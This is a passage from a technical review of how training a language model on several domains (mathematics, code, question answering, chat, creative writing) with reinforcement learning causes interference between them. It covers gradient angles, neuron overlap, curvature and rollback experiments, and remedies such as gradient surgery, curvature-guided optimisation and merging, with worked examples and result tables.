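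Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, on domains such as mathematics and code. Their stories kept nearly all of the base model's variety. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that training on precise tasks also narrows creative output, though variety of meaning could persist even if next-token entropy fell.

### Mathematics training without falling entropy

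Training on mathematics doesn't have to lower entropy. GRPO limits how far each update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its previous value. If a token starts at 0.01, the update stops pushing its probability up once it passes 0.012, whereas a token at 0.90 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.08. The rule therefore mostly limits increases for unlikely tokens.

The limit can affect whether entropy rises or falls during training, even when the task and reward stay the same. When Jin and colleagues raised it to 1.28 for the same mathematics problems, entropy increased instead of falling. But the limit does not explain the contrast Li and colleagues found between mathematics and writing, because they used 1.2 for every domain.

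Changing the reward can also preserve entropy on precise tasks. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gives extra credit for unusual ways of solving a problem. Across three model families, entropy fell steadily with standard GRPO, but with the extra credit it stayed higher and in some settings rose.

Jin and colleagues also used a bonus to keep entropy near its starting level. The model trained with the bonus kept improving on AIME24 and became more accurate than the one trained without it, so the model did not need to become less random to get better at mathematics.

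During training on mathematics alone, lower entropy went with better code but worse instruction following. The correlation between entropy and test score was −0.89 for LiveCodeBench, +0.63 for instruction following, and between −0.15 and +0.42 for the five mathematics tests. Both entropy and scores change as training goes on, so these correlations don't show that one caused the other.

Training on chat doesn't have to harm precise skills either. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on chat prompts alone, with a reward model and no drift penalty. The model's MATH500 score rose from 71.6 to 79.2, compared with 79.8 after mathematics training, and its HumanEval score rose from 58.5 to 82.3. In both tests, the model chose the most probable token at every step, so the scores wouldn't show any harm that appears only when it samples at random.

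## Where in the model does interference occur?

In the best-studied case, a model got worse at mathematics while training on question answering, and restoring about a tenth of the network's units to their earlier values recovered more than half of the loss. Across the whole model, the updates from the two domains were nearly orthogonal, so the usual test for conflict detected little.

Creative writing shares fewer of its neurons with the other domains than mathematics, code and question answering do, so training on it is less likely to damage mathematical performance. However, Ding and colleagues, who provide most of this evidence, tested writing less directly than question answering.

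### The angle between two updates

A domain's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises its reward fastest. The cosine between two domains' gradients measures how far these directions agree:

$$\cos(g_A,g_B)=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Gradient conflict means a cosine below zero.

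Suppose a model has only two parameters and its mathematics gradient is (1, 0). A small step changes the mathematics reward by roughly the dot product of the step and this gradient. The table shows that change, per unit of learning rate, for three possible gradients of a second domain.

| Second domain's gradient | Cosine | Effect on mathematics of the second domain's step | Effect of both steps together |
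|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

In the last row, joint training still improves mathematics, but only a fifth as fast as training on mathematics alone.

Two gradients can have a cosine similarity of zero and still conflict in part of the model. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) agree on the first parameter and oppose each other on the second, and these contributions cancel in the dot product.

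Random variation between sampled answers inflates the measured length of each gradient and pushes the measured cosine between two gradients towards zero. If only 1% of each gradient's squared length is signal, a true cosine of −0.5 appears as about −0.005.

### Frequent conflict or almost none

Cai and colleagues report that the gradients for mathematics and chat frequently conflicted while they trained Llama-3.1-8B on both. On Qwen2.5-7B, the amount of conflict varied between parts of the network. They plot the cosines between gradients but don't state an average or how often conflict occurred. Ding and colleagues found that the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout joint training.

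These findings may be compatible. The studies used different models and pairs of domains, and Cai and colleagues count any negative dot product as a conflict. The measured cosine between two unrelated gradients averages zero, but random variation makes it negative about half the time, so they would be counted as conflicting often. The average cosine and its spread would show whether mathematics and chat oppose each other.

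Ding and colleagues then looked at separate modules. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. For mathematics and question answering, the cosine was consistently negative in some blocks and consistently positive in others. Code and writing also showed some local conflict. Even within single modules the cosines were small, so Ding and colleagues treat them only as a hint about where interference occurs.

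Cai and colleagues tested where interference occurs indirectly, by exempting one type of module from their method, which removes the conflicting part of each module's gradients. Exempting the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, sharply lowered both mathematics and chat performance, although these layers have the fewest parameters. Exempting attention also hurt both domains, while exempting the MLP blocks hurt only chat. This suggests that a few parameters can matter a great deal, but the method also changes the size of the update, so the drops may not come from conflict alone.

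### How comparing answers could limit interference

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, argue that reinforcement learning naturally keeps domains apart. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, science, code and knights-and-knaves puzzles, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. All four domains have checkable answers. They then compared the total parameter change that each domain produced:

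| Measure | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two domains' changes | about 0.00001 | 0.1 to 1 in size |
| Average length of the change | 0.03 | 7.4 |
| Parameters that moved by more than 0.00001 | about 20% | 93% |

The GRPO cosine is about what two random directions would have in 1.5 billion dimensions. The difference in length is harder to interpret, because the supervised runs used different data and a learning rate about three times higher.

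Test scores followed the same pattern. Training on the four domains in sequence with GRPO raised the score in every domain. Logic rose from 31.0 to 43.0, whereas supervised training in the same order lowered it to 9.0. When Zhu and colleagues trained on one domain at a time with GRPO, only one of the twelve scores on other domains fell, by 0.4 points. However, a general improvement, such as learning to finish within the 8,000-token limit, could have hidden small losses.

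Their explanation starts from the fact that GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. For answer $k$, let $S_k=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid p)$ be the direction that makes the answer more probable. Split it into the group's average $\bar S$ and a remainder $\delta S_k$. The average then drops out of the gradient:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k\,(\bar S+\delta S_k)=\frac{\bar S}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k+\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k\,\delta S_k=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k\,\delta S_k$$

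For example, suppose two answers have directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) and advantages of +1 and −1. The large first component cancels, leaving an average gradient of (0, 1). Supervised fine-tuning has no negative advantages, so the large component remains. If that component is similar in every domain, supervised updates from different domains will overlap heavily, but GRPO updates will not.

Zhu and colleagues use this to limit the expected dot product of the gradients for domains $i$ and $j$:

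$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}\,[g_i\cdot g_j]\bigr|\le V_iV_j$$

Here $V_i^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of the remainders in domain $i$. The typical remainder was about 0.01 long, so the limit is around 0.0001. The equivalent limit for supervised fine-tuning is about 50, because it uses the full directions, which were about 7.1 long.

This limits the size of the interaction but not the angle between the gradients. Two gradients of length 0.01 pointing in exactly opposite directions satisfy the limit and have a cosine of −1. Small gradients also don't guarantee small steps, because common optimisers rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size.

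Zhu and colleagues explain the angle by arguing that the remainders for two domains come from independent samples, and that independent vectors in a very large space are usually almost orthogonal. But independent sampling alone can't explain the angle. Two random halves of a mathematics dataset are also independent samples, yet their gradients agree on average because they train the same skill. Whether two domains' gradients agree or conflict depends on what the domains have in common.

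Zhu and colleagues partly concede this in an appendix. They derive a limit of roughly $\gamma G$ on the cosine, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the two domains' remainders can line up and $G$ is the number of answers per prompt. They used 16 answers per prompt, so a $\gamma$ of 0.01 limits the cosine to 0.16, but a $\gamma$ of 0.0625 allows any cosine.

The same paper did find interference between some domains that all have verifiable rewards. Zhu and colleagues trained one model on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, then merged it with the mathematics model. The merged model did 4.0% worse on mathematics and 6.0% worse on the puzzles than the separate models. Merging the puzzle model with the code model caused losses of 3.3% and 4.9%.

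The theory also applies to writing, since advantages from a judge add up to zero too. The protection it describes could be weaker there if stories written for one prompt differ more from each other than solutions to one problem do, because the remainders would be larger. Zhu and colleagues did not train on writing, and they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which probably made their groups more uniform than the usual temperature of 1 would.

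*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) offers the related explanation that updates shrink as the model improves and its advantages fade. It measured the total strength of opposed updates between tasks at 0.64 to 0.78 with reinforcement learning and 4.83 to 7.75 with supervised fine-tuning. With GRPO, this protection against interference would be weaker for writing scored on a continuous scale, because rewards rarely tie and the advantages stay full-sized.

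### Changed neurons and active neurons

Ding and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning barely changes most of a model's parameters. In their four single-domain experts, between 77% and 89% of parameters changed by less than 0.0000001 in absolute terms and less than 0.1% of their original value. Changes were similarly sparse in the stages of their sequential run, where 84.0% of parameters changed by less than the absolute threshold during the question-answering stage and 88.3% during the writing stage.

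Sparse updates could still interfere if two domains changed the same few parameters. To check this, Ding and colleagues compared neurons in the MLP blocks. A neuron here means one internal channel and its input and output parameters. In each layer, they selected the 10% of neurons that training on each domain had changed most. They measured the overlap between two domains' sets with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. They did the same for the 10% of neurons that were most active while the model processed each domain's texts.

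The last column below converts the coefficients into the approximate share of one domain's top neurons that also belong to the other's.

| Neurons | Domains | Jaccard coefficient | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | – | 0.05 | 10% |
| Most changed | Every pair | Below 0.19 | Below 32% |
| Most active | Writing and each other domain | 0.263 to 0.296 | 42% to 46% |
| Most active | Mathematics and question answering | 0.515 | 68% |

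Ding and colleagues describe the overlap in changed neurons as weak, although a coefficient near 0.19 is over three times the level expected by chance. The overlap in active neurons is much larger between mathematics and question answering. Training on question answering can therefore affect mathematics by changing a neuron that the model uses to solve mathematics problems, even if mathematics training never changed that neuron.

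Overlap alone doesn't show whether training on one domain will help or hurt another. Ding and colleagues calculated the cosine between two domains' changes to the neurons that both had changed heavily. The changes from code and mathematics mostly pointed in similar directions at every depth, which fits the large gain in mathematics from training on code. The changes from mathematics and question answering pointed in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 but in similar directions in layers 14 to 21. Of these shared neurons, 97.4% were also among the most active in both domains.

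### What the overlaps imply about writing

If damage spreads through neurons that two domains share, training on writing should harm mathematics less than training on question answering does. The sequential runs fit this prediction. In one run, training on writing lowered the mathematics score by about a third as much as training on question answering did, and in the other it didn't lower the score at all.

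The measure of active neurons also does not use reward. It depends on the texts that the model reads and writes, so the low overlap would probably remain if a fixed check scored the stories instead of a judge. To that extent, the separation between writing and mathematics comes from the content of the tasks. It does not measure how much readers disagree or how noisy the judge is.

But low overlap doesn't rule out interference from writing. Writing shares over 40% of its most active neurons with mathematics, about four times the chance level. The comparison also covers only MLP neurons and leaves out the final layer, which determines the next token in every domain. Li and colleagues propose that writing makes all outputs more random. That effect would act through the final layer, so it could occur even if the overlap elsewhere were zero.

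### How a small update can do harm

Orthogonal gradients rule out harm only for very small steps. For larger changes, the curvature of the loss also matters. The loss $L$ is a quantity that training lowers, in this case for mathematics. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters at the end of the mathematics stage and $\delta$ the total change that question answering then makes. Ding and colleagues split the effect on the mathematics loss into two terms:

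$$L(\theta^*+\delta)-L(\theta^*)=g^\top\delta+\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\bar H\,\delta$$

The first-order term $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the mathematics gradient at $\theta^*$, is zero if $\delta$ is orthogonal to $g$ and small if mathematics training has nearly converged. The second term depends on $\bar H$, an average of the loss's second derivatives along the straight line from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*+\delta$. Using this average makes the equation exact for any smooth loss.

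Suppose the mathematics loss near a checkpoint at (0, 0) is $L(x,y)=y+50x^2$, so its gradient at the checkpoint is (0, 1). Training on question answering then moves the parameters by (0.1, 0). This step is orthogonal to the gradient, so the first-order change in the loss is zero, but the loss still rises by $50\times0.1^2=0.5$. If the coefficient of $x^2$ were 0.5 instead of 50, the same step would raise the loss by only 0.005. The harm therefore depends on how sensitive the mathematics loss is to changes in the direction of the step.

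If curvature is constant, doubling the change to the model quadruples the damage. The question-answering stage was 2.2 times as long as the writing stage, so if every step moved the model equally far in the same direction, length alone would make the question-answering stage about five times as harmful. Real updates change direction, so the effect of length is probably smaller, but it could still account for much of the gap between the two domains.

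The near-zero cosine also does not show that curvature caused the damage. Ding and colleagues measured the cosine at single moments in a joint run, whereas $\delta$ is the sum of hundreds of steps in a sequential run. They did not calculate either term for the change from the mathematics checkpoint to the question-answering checkpoint, so the first-order term may have contributed too.

### Undoing selected changes

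A more direct test is to undo part of the change and see whether mathematics performance recovers. Ding and colleagues took the model from the end of the question-answering stage and restored selected neurons to their values from before that stage, with no further training. They prioritized neurons that were active in both domains and that question-answering training had changed a lot, in a direction opposing the earlier mathematics update. A larger version of the test also restored parts of the attention blocks, chosen by the size and direction of their change.

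| Units restored | Share of units | Mathematics score | Mathematics loss recovered | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| Random MLP neurons | 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| MLP neurons chosen by all three criteria | 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| MLP and attention units | 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |
| Whole model | 100% | 66.49 | 100% | −1.81 |

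The larger version recovered 57.4% of the lost mathematics performance and gave up only about 7% of the model's question-answering gains. Much of the damage was therefore separable from the new skill. This is the strongest evidence that the interference was local, because it comes from changing the model and testing it again.

The random control covers only the smaller version and uses a single random selection. Ding and colleagues report no scores for a random 9.8% of units, so part of the 57.4% could come from undoing that much of the update, regardless of which units are chosen.

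The small version doesn't clearly show which criterion matters. All ten selection rules tested at 1.3% raised the mathematics score, by 0.63 to 1.35 points. Choosing neurons by activity alone recovered the same 20.4% as using all three criteria when the number of neurons per layer stayed the same. When activity also determined how many neurons to restore in each layer, recovery fell to 16.6%. The full rule chose most of its neurons from the early and late layers, so depth may be part of the explanation.

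Ding and colleagues did not undo changes from the writing stage in the same way. Doing so would show whether training on writing damages mathematics through the same units as training on question answering, through different units, or through changes spread across the model. They also caution that their selection is one practical choice and does not identify the smallest set of parameters responsible.

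### Curvature during question-answering training

Ding and colleagues tested whether mathematics was especially sensitive to the changes they had undone by measuring the curvature of the mathematics loss along the direction of the 9.8% rollback. They moved the model slightly forwards and backwards along this direction and compared the mathematics gradients at the two points, using the same answers and rewards both times. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with two random selections of units, one with the same number of units in each layer as the rollback and the other with only the same total.

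| Checkpoint | Selected direction | Random, matched by layer | Random, matched in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of mathematics stage | +3.23 | +0.72 | +0.43 |
| Question answering, step 150 | +17.2 | +13.4 | +7.77 |
| Question answering, step 300 | −8.69 | +7.47 | +4.35 |
| Question answering, step 450 | −4.28 | −1.00 | −0.73 |

At the end of the mathematics stage, the curvature along the selected direction was 4.5 and 7.4 times that along the random directions. This supports the idea that question answering moved the model in directions to which mathematics was sensitive. With a smaller test movement, the estimate for the selected direction halved to 1.58 thousandths but was still 4.0 and 5.1 times the random values, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute figures.

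The curvature along the selected direction had become negative by step 300, the checkpoint used for the rollback test. The loss bends downwards there, so the picture of a model being pushed up the side of a valley no longer holds. The damage calculation needs the average curvature along the straight line between the mathematics and question-answering checkpoints, which can't be determined from measurements at a few points on the training path.

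Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured this average. They also note that their theory doesn't predict benchmark scores and that it assumes a fixed, smooth loss, whereas the loss in reinforcement learning changes as the model writes new answers. The curvature explanation depends on these assumptions, but the rollback result does not.

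## Which training methods reduce interference, and what does their success show?

Several methods raise average scores above those of plain joint training, usually by one to five points. They order the domains, edit their gradients, or add a term that rewards agreement between them. Much of the gain often comes from a single test. The gains also provide little evidence about why domains interfere, because most of these methods would help whether the conflict came from the task or from the reward.

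### Choosing the order of domains

Backward transfer is the effect of training on one task on the score in another. Li and colleagues measure it as a change in the logarithm of accuracy, but their printed formula doesn't match this description:

$$\mathrm{BWT}_{ij}=\log \mathrm{Acc}(\theta_i,T_i)-\log \mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0,T_i)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\theta_i$ is the model after training on task $i$, and $\mathrm{Acc}(\theta,T)$ is a model's accuracy on task $T$. Both terms test the model on task $i$, so task $j$ drops out and the formula gives only the improvement in the task used for training. The intended formula must test both models on task $j$:

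$$\mathrm{BWT}_{ij}=\log \mathrm{Acc}(\theta_i,T_j)-\log \mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0,T_j)$$

For example, training on mathematics lowered the question-answering score from 41.5 to 37.9, which is a transfer of $\log(37.9/41.5)\approx-0.09$.

Li and colleagues predict the result of a whole sequence by assuming that training on a domain always brings it to its single-domain expert's score, and that each later domain then multiplies that score by a fixed factor. The question-answering expert scored 51.3, so a later mathematics stage should lower the score to about $51.3\times37.9/41.5\approx47$. At each step, their algorithm picks the domain that training on the remaining ones would harm least. It chose code, mathematics, question answering and then writing.

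The predictions were accurate for some domains and poor for others. For one training order (question answering, mathematics, code, then writing), the method predicted a question-answering score of 38.8, and the trained model scored 39.0. The method predicted 36.7 for code, but the model scored 31.6. A question-answering prediction calculated from the paper's main table of scores would be about 46 for this order, so the transfer values behind the predictions seem to come from other measurements.

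The recommended order averaged 58.1 over the four domains, compared with 54.7 for joint training and 51.6 for TIES-merging. The paper reports these gains of 3.4 and 6.4 points as relative improvements of 6.2% and 12.4%. The gains over joint training were 5.6 points in mathematics, 3.4 in question answering, 3.3 in code and 1.2 in writing. About two thirds of the advantage over merging came from writing, which had only 20 test questions.

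In *Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on code, mathematics, science and writing in the same order and found almost no benefit. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sequential training averaged 56.75 and joint training averaged 56.62. They appear to have reused the published order without measuring transfer on their own data, so their result is evidence against a universal best order but not against choosing an order by measuring transfer.

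Ordering by backward transfer needs only a table of scores, so it would work equally well whether later training changed the answer format, raised entropy or overwrote shared neurons. Its success therefore doesn't favour any of these explanations of interference.

### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Gradient surgery, which dates from 2020, acts during joint training. When the gradients of domains $A$ and $B$ have a negative dot product, it removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

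$$g_A'=g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B,\qquad g_B'=g_B-\frac{g_B\cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A$$

The training program then adds $g_A'$ and $g_B'$. For example, if the mathematics gradient is (1, 0) and the second domain's gradient is (−0.8, 0.6), surgery turns them into (0.36, 0.48) and (0, 0.6), which add up to (0.36, 1.08). The step now improves mathematics by 0.36 per unit of learning rate, compared with 0.2 without surgery.

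But the original sum, (0.2, 0.6), points in exactly the same direction. Surgery has only made the step 1.8 times as long. For any two conflicting gradients with cosine $c$, the result is

$$g_A'+g_B'=\left(1-c\,\frac{\lVert g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert}\right)g_A+\left(1-c\,\frac{\lVert g_A\rVert}{\lVert g_B\rVert}\right)g_B$$

Because $c$ is negative, both weights are above 1, and the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. If the mathematics gradient is a quarter as long as the chat gradient and $c=-0.2$, mathematics gets a weight of 1.8 and chat 1.05. With two domains, surgery therefore reweights the gradients when they conflict. It could help by correcting an imbalance in gradient size. Cai and colleagues found both imbalance and conflict when they trained Llama on mathematics and chat.

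Their version, Modular Gradient Surgery, applies the formula separately to each module of the network, so a conflict in one attention block leaves the other blocks' gradients unchanged. They compared it with plain joint training, surgery on the whole gradient at once, and a method that normalises advantages within each task.

| Model | Joint training method | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following | General knowledge and logic | Average of 11 tests |
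|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Plain | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen | Normalised advantages | 58.8 | 42.5 | 27.3 | 34.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen | Whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen | Per-module surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 44.9 |
| Llama | Plain | 34.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Llama | Whole-model surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.1 |
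| Llama | Per-module surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 23.0 | 29.3 | 30.2 |

Per-module surgery raised the overall average by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. Whole-model surgery came within 0.7 points of the per-module result on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama, so most of the gain did not depend on treating each module separately.

About two thirds of the Qwen gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. AlpacaEval also accounted for the whole chat loss in plain joint training. The 1.1-point gain in mathematics is equivalent to solving about one more AIME24 problem. On Llama, per-module surgery left mathematics slightly below plain joint training, while whole-model surgery raised it by 3.2 points.

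Normalising advantages gained 1.5 points on Qwen. AlpacaEval rose by enough to account for the entire gain, and the other ten tests together fell slightly. The comparison therefore mainly shows which methods restored performance on one chat benchmark. It does not establish that uneven reward scales cause a third of the interference and gradient conflict the rest.

When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third training domain, per-module surgery still improved scores by 5.3 points on Llama, but by only 0.4 on Qwen. Whole-model surgery scored 1.6 points below plain joint training on Qwen. The size of the benefit therefore depends on which domains are trained together, even for the same starting model.

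Gradient surgery requires storing a separate gradient for each domain. Liang and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried it on the whole model. Cai and colleagues spread the gradients over several processors and report that editing them took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run.

### Updating for one domain at a time

Liang and colleagues avoid storing all the gradients by updating the model for one domain at a time. In their method, Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization (CGPO), the model first writes and scores answers from every domain. The program then goes through the domains in random order, updating the model for each one with a gradient calculated at the current parameters. Finally, it multiplies the total change by a coefficient, which is 1.2 in the main experiments.

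If domain $A$ goes first with learning rate $\eta$, domain $B$'s gradient becomes approximately

$$g_B(\theta+\eta g_A)\approx g_B(\theta)+\eta H_B\,g_A$$

where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $B$'s reward. The extra term carries information about how $A$'s step has changed the best direction for $B$. Averaging over both orders gives an extra step proportional to

$$H_B\,g_A+H_A\,g_B=\nabla_\theta\,(g_A\cdot g_B)$$

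This moves the model towards parameters where the two gradients agree more.

CGPO raised the average over seven benchmarks from 56.62 to 59.59 on the 7B Qwen model and from 49.04 to 50.42 on the 3B model. Writing scores rose by 3.4 points on the 7B model and 4.4 on the 3B model, while MATH500 fell by less than half a point on both. Training took 4% longer on the 7B model and 8% longer on the 3B model.

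A third of the 7B gain came from GPQA-Diamond, which rose from 19.70 to 26.77. The first score is below what guessing should give, so much of this improvement may come from the model giving a readable answer more often. The study also has no single-domain experts, so it doesn't show how much interference there was to remove.

The ablations only partly support the theory. In the theory, the random order of domains turns the extra terms into a push towards agreement. But with the domains in a fixed order, the 7B average was 58.48, still 1.9 points above joint training, so most of the gain did not need the random order. The fixed order was also better on MATH500 and writing.

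Changing the final coefficient from 1.2 to 0.9 or 1.5 lowered the average to about 58.1, still higher than joint training. Liang and colleagues argue from this that larger steps don't explain the improvement. They also scale each domain's gradient by its share of the batch, so that the separate updates add up to one ordinary step. This works for plain gradient steps, but if the optimiser rescales each gradient by its recent size, as Adam does, it would largely undo the scaling, and four updates could move the model further than one. A joint run with four updates per batch would test whether the extra updates explain the gain.

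Yu and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that the curvature term in the total update shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the direct interaction between gradients shrinks only in proportion to it. At the learning rate of 0.000001 that Liang and colleagues used, the curvature term would matter only if the second derivatives were very large.

### Using helpful interactions as well as harmful ones

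The total interaction between prompts can be near zero because every interaction is weak, or because strong helpful and harmful interactions cancel out. Yu and colleagues found a near-zero total that included sizeable interactions of both signs. Sampling noise would also produce both signs, so this finding alone doesn't show that the model has useful structure to share between domains.

Their method, Multi-domain Contrastive Policy Optimization, works with parts of answers. It splits each answer into segments at the tokens where the model was most uncertain. For segments $u$ and $v$, it estimates the dot product of their gradients, $\kappa_{uv}$. A positive value means that a small update on $v$ would also help $u$. The method keeps the strongest 20% of the positive pairs and the strongest 20% of the negative pairs, then adds this loss for each segment $u$:

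$$-\log\frac{\sum_{v\in P_u}\exp(\kappa_{uv}/\tau)}{\sum_{v\in P_u\cup N_u}\exp(\kappa_{uv}/\tau)}$$

$P_u$ and $N_u$ are the helpful and harmful segments, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest values dominate. Lowering the loss increases agreement with helpful segments relative to harmful ones. One version compares segments from different domains, and another compares segments from different prompts in the same domain.

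The ablation on Qwen3-8B tested the within-domain and cross-domain losses separately and together. Joint training with DAPO averaged 52.66 over ten benchmarks. Adding only the within-domain loss raised the average to 54.54, adding only the cross-domain loss raised it to 54.71, and adding both raised it to 56.58. Adding the within-domain loss alone, which does not compare domains, therefore produced almost half of the full gain.

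The joint model beat the single-domain experts, which averaged 55.53, by 1.05 points, but the experts trained without the extra within-domain loss. They might also have improved with it, in which case some interference would remain.

Yu and colleagues also tested several earlier remedies on the same five checkable domains, using three random seeds per method. The ranges in the table are standard deviations across seeds.

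| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.71 ± 0.74 | 51.40 ± 1.20 |
| DAPO | 49.92 ± 0.40 | 52.66 ± 0.96 |
| Per-module gradient surgery | 49.80 ± 0.87 | 52.57 ± 1.69 |
| Multi-Task GRPO (sampling and task weights) | 49.85 ± 1.06 | 52.97 ± 1.38 |
| CGPO | 50.05 ± 0.73 | 53.41 ± 1.06 |
| Contrastive method with DAPO | 53.23 ± 0.41 | 56.58 ± 0.74 |

The three earlier remedies scored 1.1 to 2.0 points higher than GRPO but were within a point of DAPO, which has no special treatment for multiple domains. A general improvement to the training algorithm helped about as much as methods designed to reduce interference. The contrastive method has a clearer advantage, but this result comes from its developers' own tests and depends on the settings. With at most eight segments per answer instead of 16, the method's average on Qwen3-8B fell from 56.58 to 54.08.

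### Protecting or refreshing an earlier skill

*CARE-RL* presents a method for sequential training. After each stage, it records how the parameters of each layer changed and extracts the main directions of that change, keeping enough of them to account for 95% of its squared size. In later stages, it splits every proposed update $\delta$ into components $s_iQ_i$ along these directions and a remainder $\delta_\perp$. It then applies

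$$\tilde\delta=\delta_\perp+1.2\sum_{s_i>0}s_iQ_i+0.2\sum_{s_i<0}s_iQ_i$$

If an earlier stage moved the model along (1, 0) and the next update, from mathematics training, would be (−0.5, 1), the method changes that update to (−0.1, 1). This removes most of the movement against the earlier direction and leaves the second component unchanged.

After training on instruction following, chat and then mathematics, the full system averaged 47.9 on Qwen2.5-7B and 50.7 on Qwen3-4B, which is 1.0 and 0.9 points above the strongest baselines. The system also uses a new reward model for chat, so the totals don't show how much the projection contributed. The projection protects only against movement back along earlier directions. It would not prevent harm from an orthogonal step in a direction where the earlier skill is sensitive, which is the mechanism that Ding and colleagues propose.

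A less demanding remedy is to repair the loss afterward. During Ding and colleagues' four-stage run, the mathematics score fell from 66.49 at the end of the mathematics stage to 57.66 at the end of the run. They then trained briefly on mathematics again, which raised the score to 66.04 and recovered 95% of the loss. Scores in the other domains changed only slightly.

Such a quick recovery suggests that the later stages had not erased most of the skill. If they had, relearning it should have taken about as much training as the first time. The finding agrees with the rollback experiment, which undid much of the damage without further training. The model may have kept most of the skill while a smaller change stopped it from using it.

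The recovery does not show what that smaller change was. The refresh could have restored useful reasoning steps or retaught the model to finish within the token limit. Fast progress may also be normal at the start of any mathematics stage. Before its first mathematics stage, the same model scored 59.63, about two points above where the refresh began. Giving that earlier version an equally short mathematics stage would show how much of the recovery depended on previous mathematics training.

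### Merging experts, distilling them and developers' recipes

Training experts separately prevents their gradients from competing, but the conflict can return when developers combine them. When Cai and colleagues averaged the parameters of Qwen models, the merged model scored 59.6 in mathematics but only 6.9 in chat, compared with 47.9 for the chat expert. Li and colleagues' merged model beat joint training by 2.3 points in code and 1.0 in question answering, but its writing win rate fell to 67.5 from the starting model's 74.2. That drop amounts to little more than one test question. Still, both studies suggest that parameter averaging can preserve precise skills while losing open-ended ones.

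*To Mix or To Merge* gives little reason to train experts separately for checkable domains. Joint training roughly matched distillation with much less compute, and it beat parameter merging. The study did not cover writing, so these results may not hold there.

Developers use all of these arrangements. Qwen3's developers trained it in stages and mixed many tasks in the last one. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes merging three separately trained models. According to Li and colleagues, Cohere built Command A by alternating between training experts and merging their parameters, during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cohere then finished with preference training.

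These recipes show that developers have found several workable arrangements, but none of the accounts provides a well-controlled comparison of how much interference each arrangement causes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores after successive stages, which help show where performance dropped, but it has no matched run that mixes or merges the same domains. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* based its decision to merge on preliminary trials.

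### Why a successful remedy is weak evidence about the cause

A domain's gradient depends on both the reward, which sets each answer's advantage, and the task, which shapes the prompts and answers. Gradient surgery uses only the gradient and does not separate their effects. Suppose the chat gradient makes answers shorter and the mathematics gradient makes them longer. Good conversation may need short replies, or the chat judge may mistakenly prefer them. Both cases can produce the same pair of gradients, so surgery would make the same correction and might produce the same gain.

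The same reasoning applies to the other remedies. A schedule can protect mathematics from any later stage that harms it, and a refresh can restore a skill after many kinds of damage. A method's success is evidence about the cause of interference only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. If a method has an 80% chance of working when the task causes interference and a 70% chance when the reward does, its success raises the probability that the task is the cause from 50% to only 53%.

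Liang and colleagues argue that writing, as the most subjective domain, should conflict most with the others, and that its faster reward growth under CGPO is strong evidence that the method reduces conflict. But writing also differed from the other domains in its prompts and its judge, and a general improvement in training could also have raised its reward. Code, whose reward came from unit tests, improved too. In tests by Yu and colleagues that included no writing, CGPO beat GRPO by 2.0 points on the larger model, so the method doesn't need a subjective domain to produce a gain.

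A remedy's failure is also hard to interpret. Most of the chat loss in Cai and colleagues' joint run remained after they normalised advantages, but a noisy or biased judge could still have caused it.

The format rule in Cai and colleagues' preliminary trials is more informative because it changed the mathematics reward but not the chat task. The strict version of the rule prevented the large drop in mathematics performance during later chat training, but a looser version, which required the same markers in any order, did not. The runs with the looser rule also had an entropy bonus, so they differed from the strict runs in more than the reward.

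## What changes when the task stays the same and only the reward differs?

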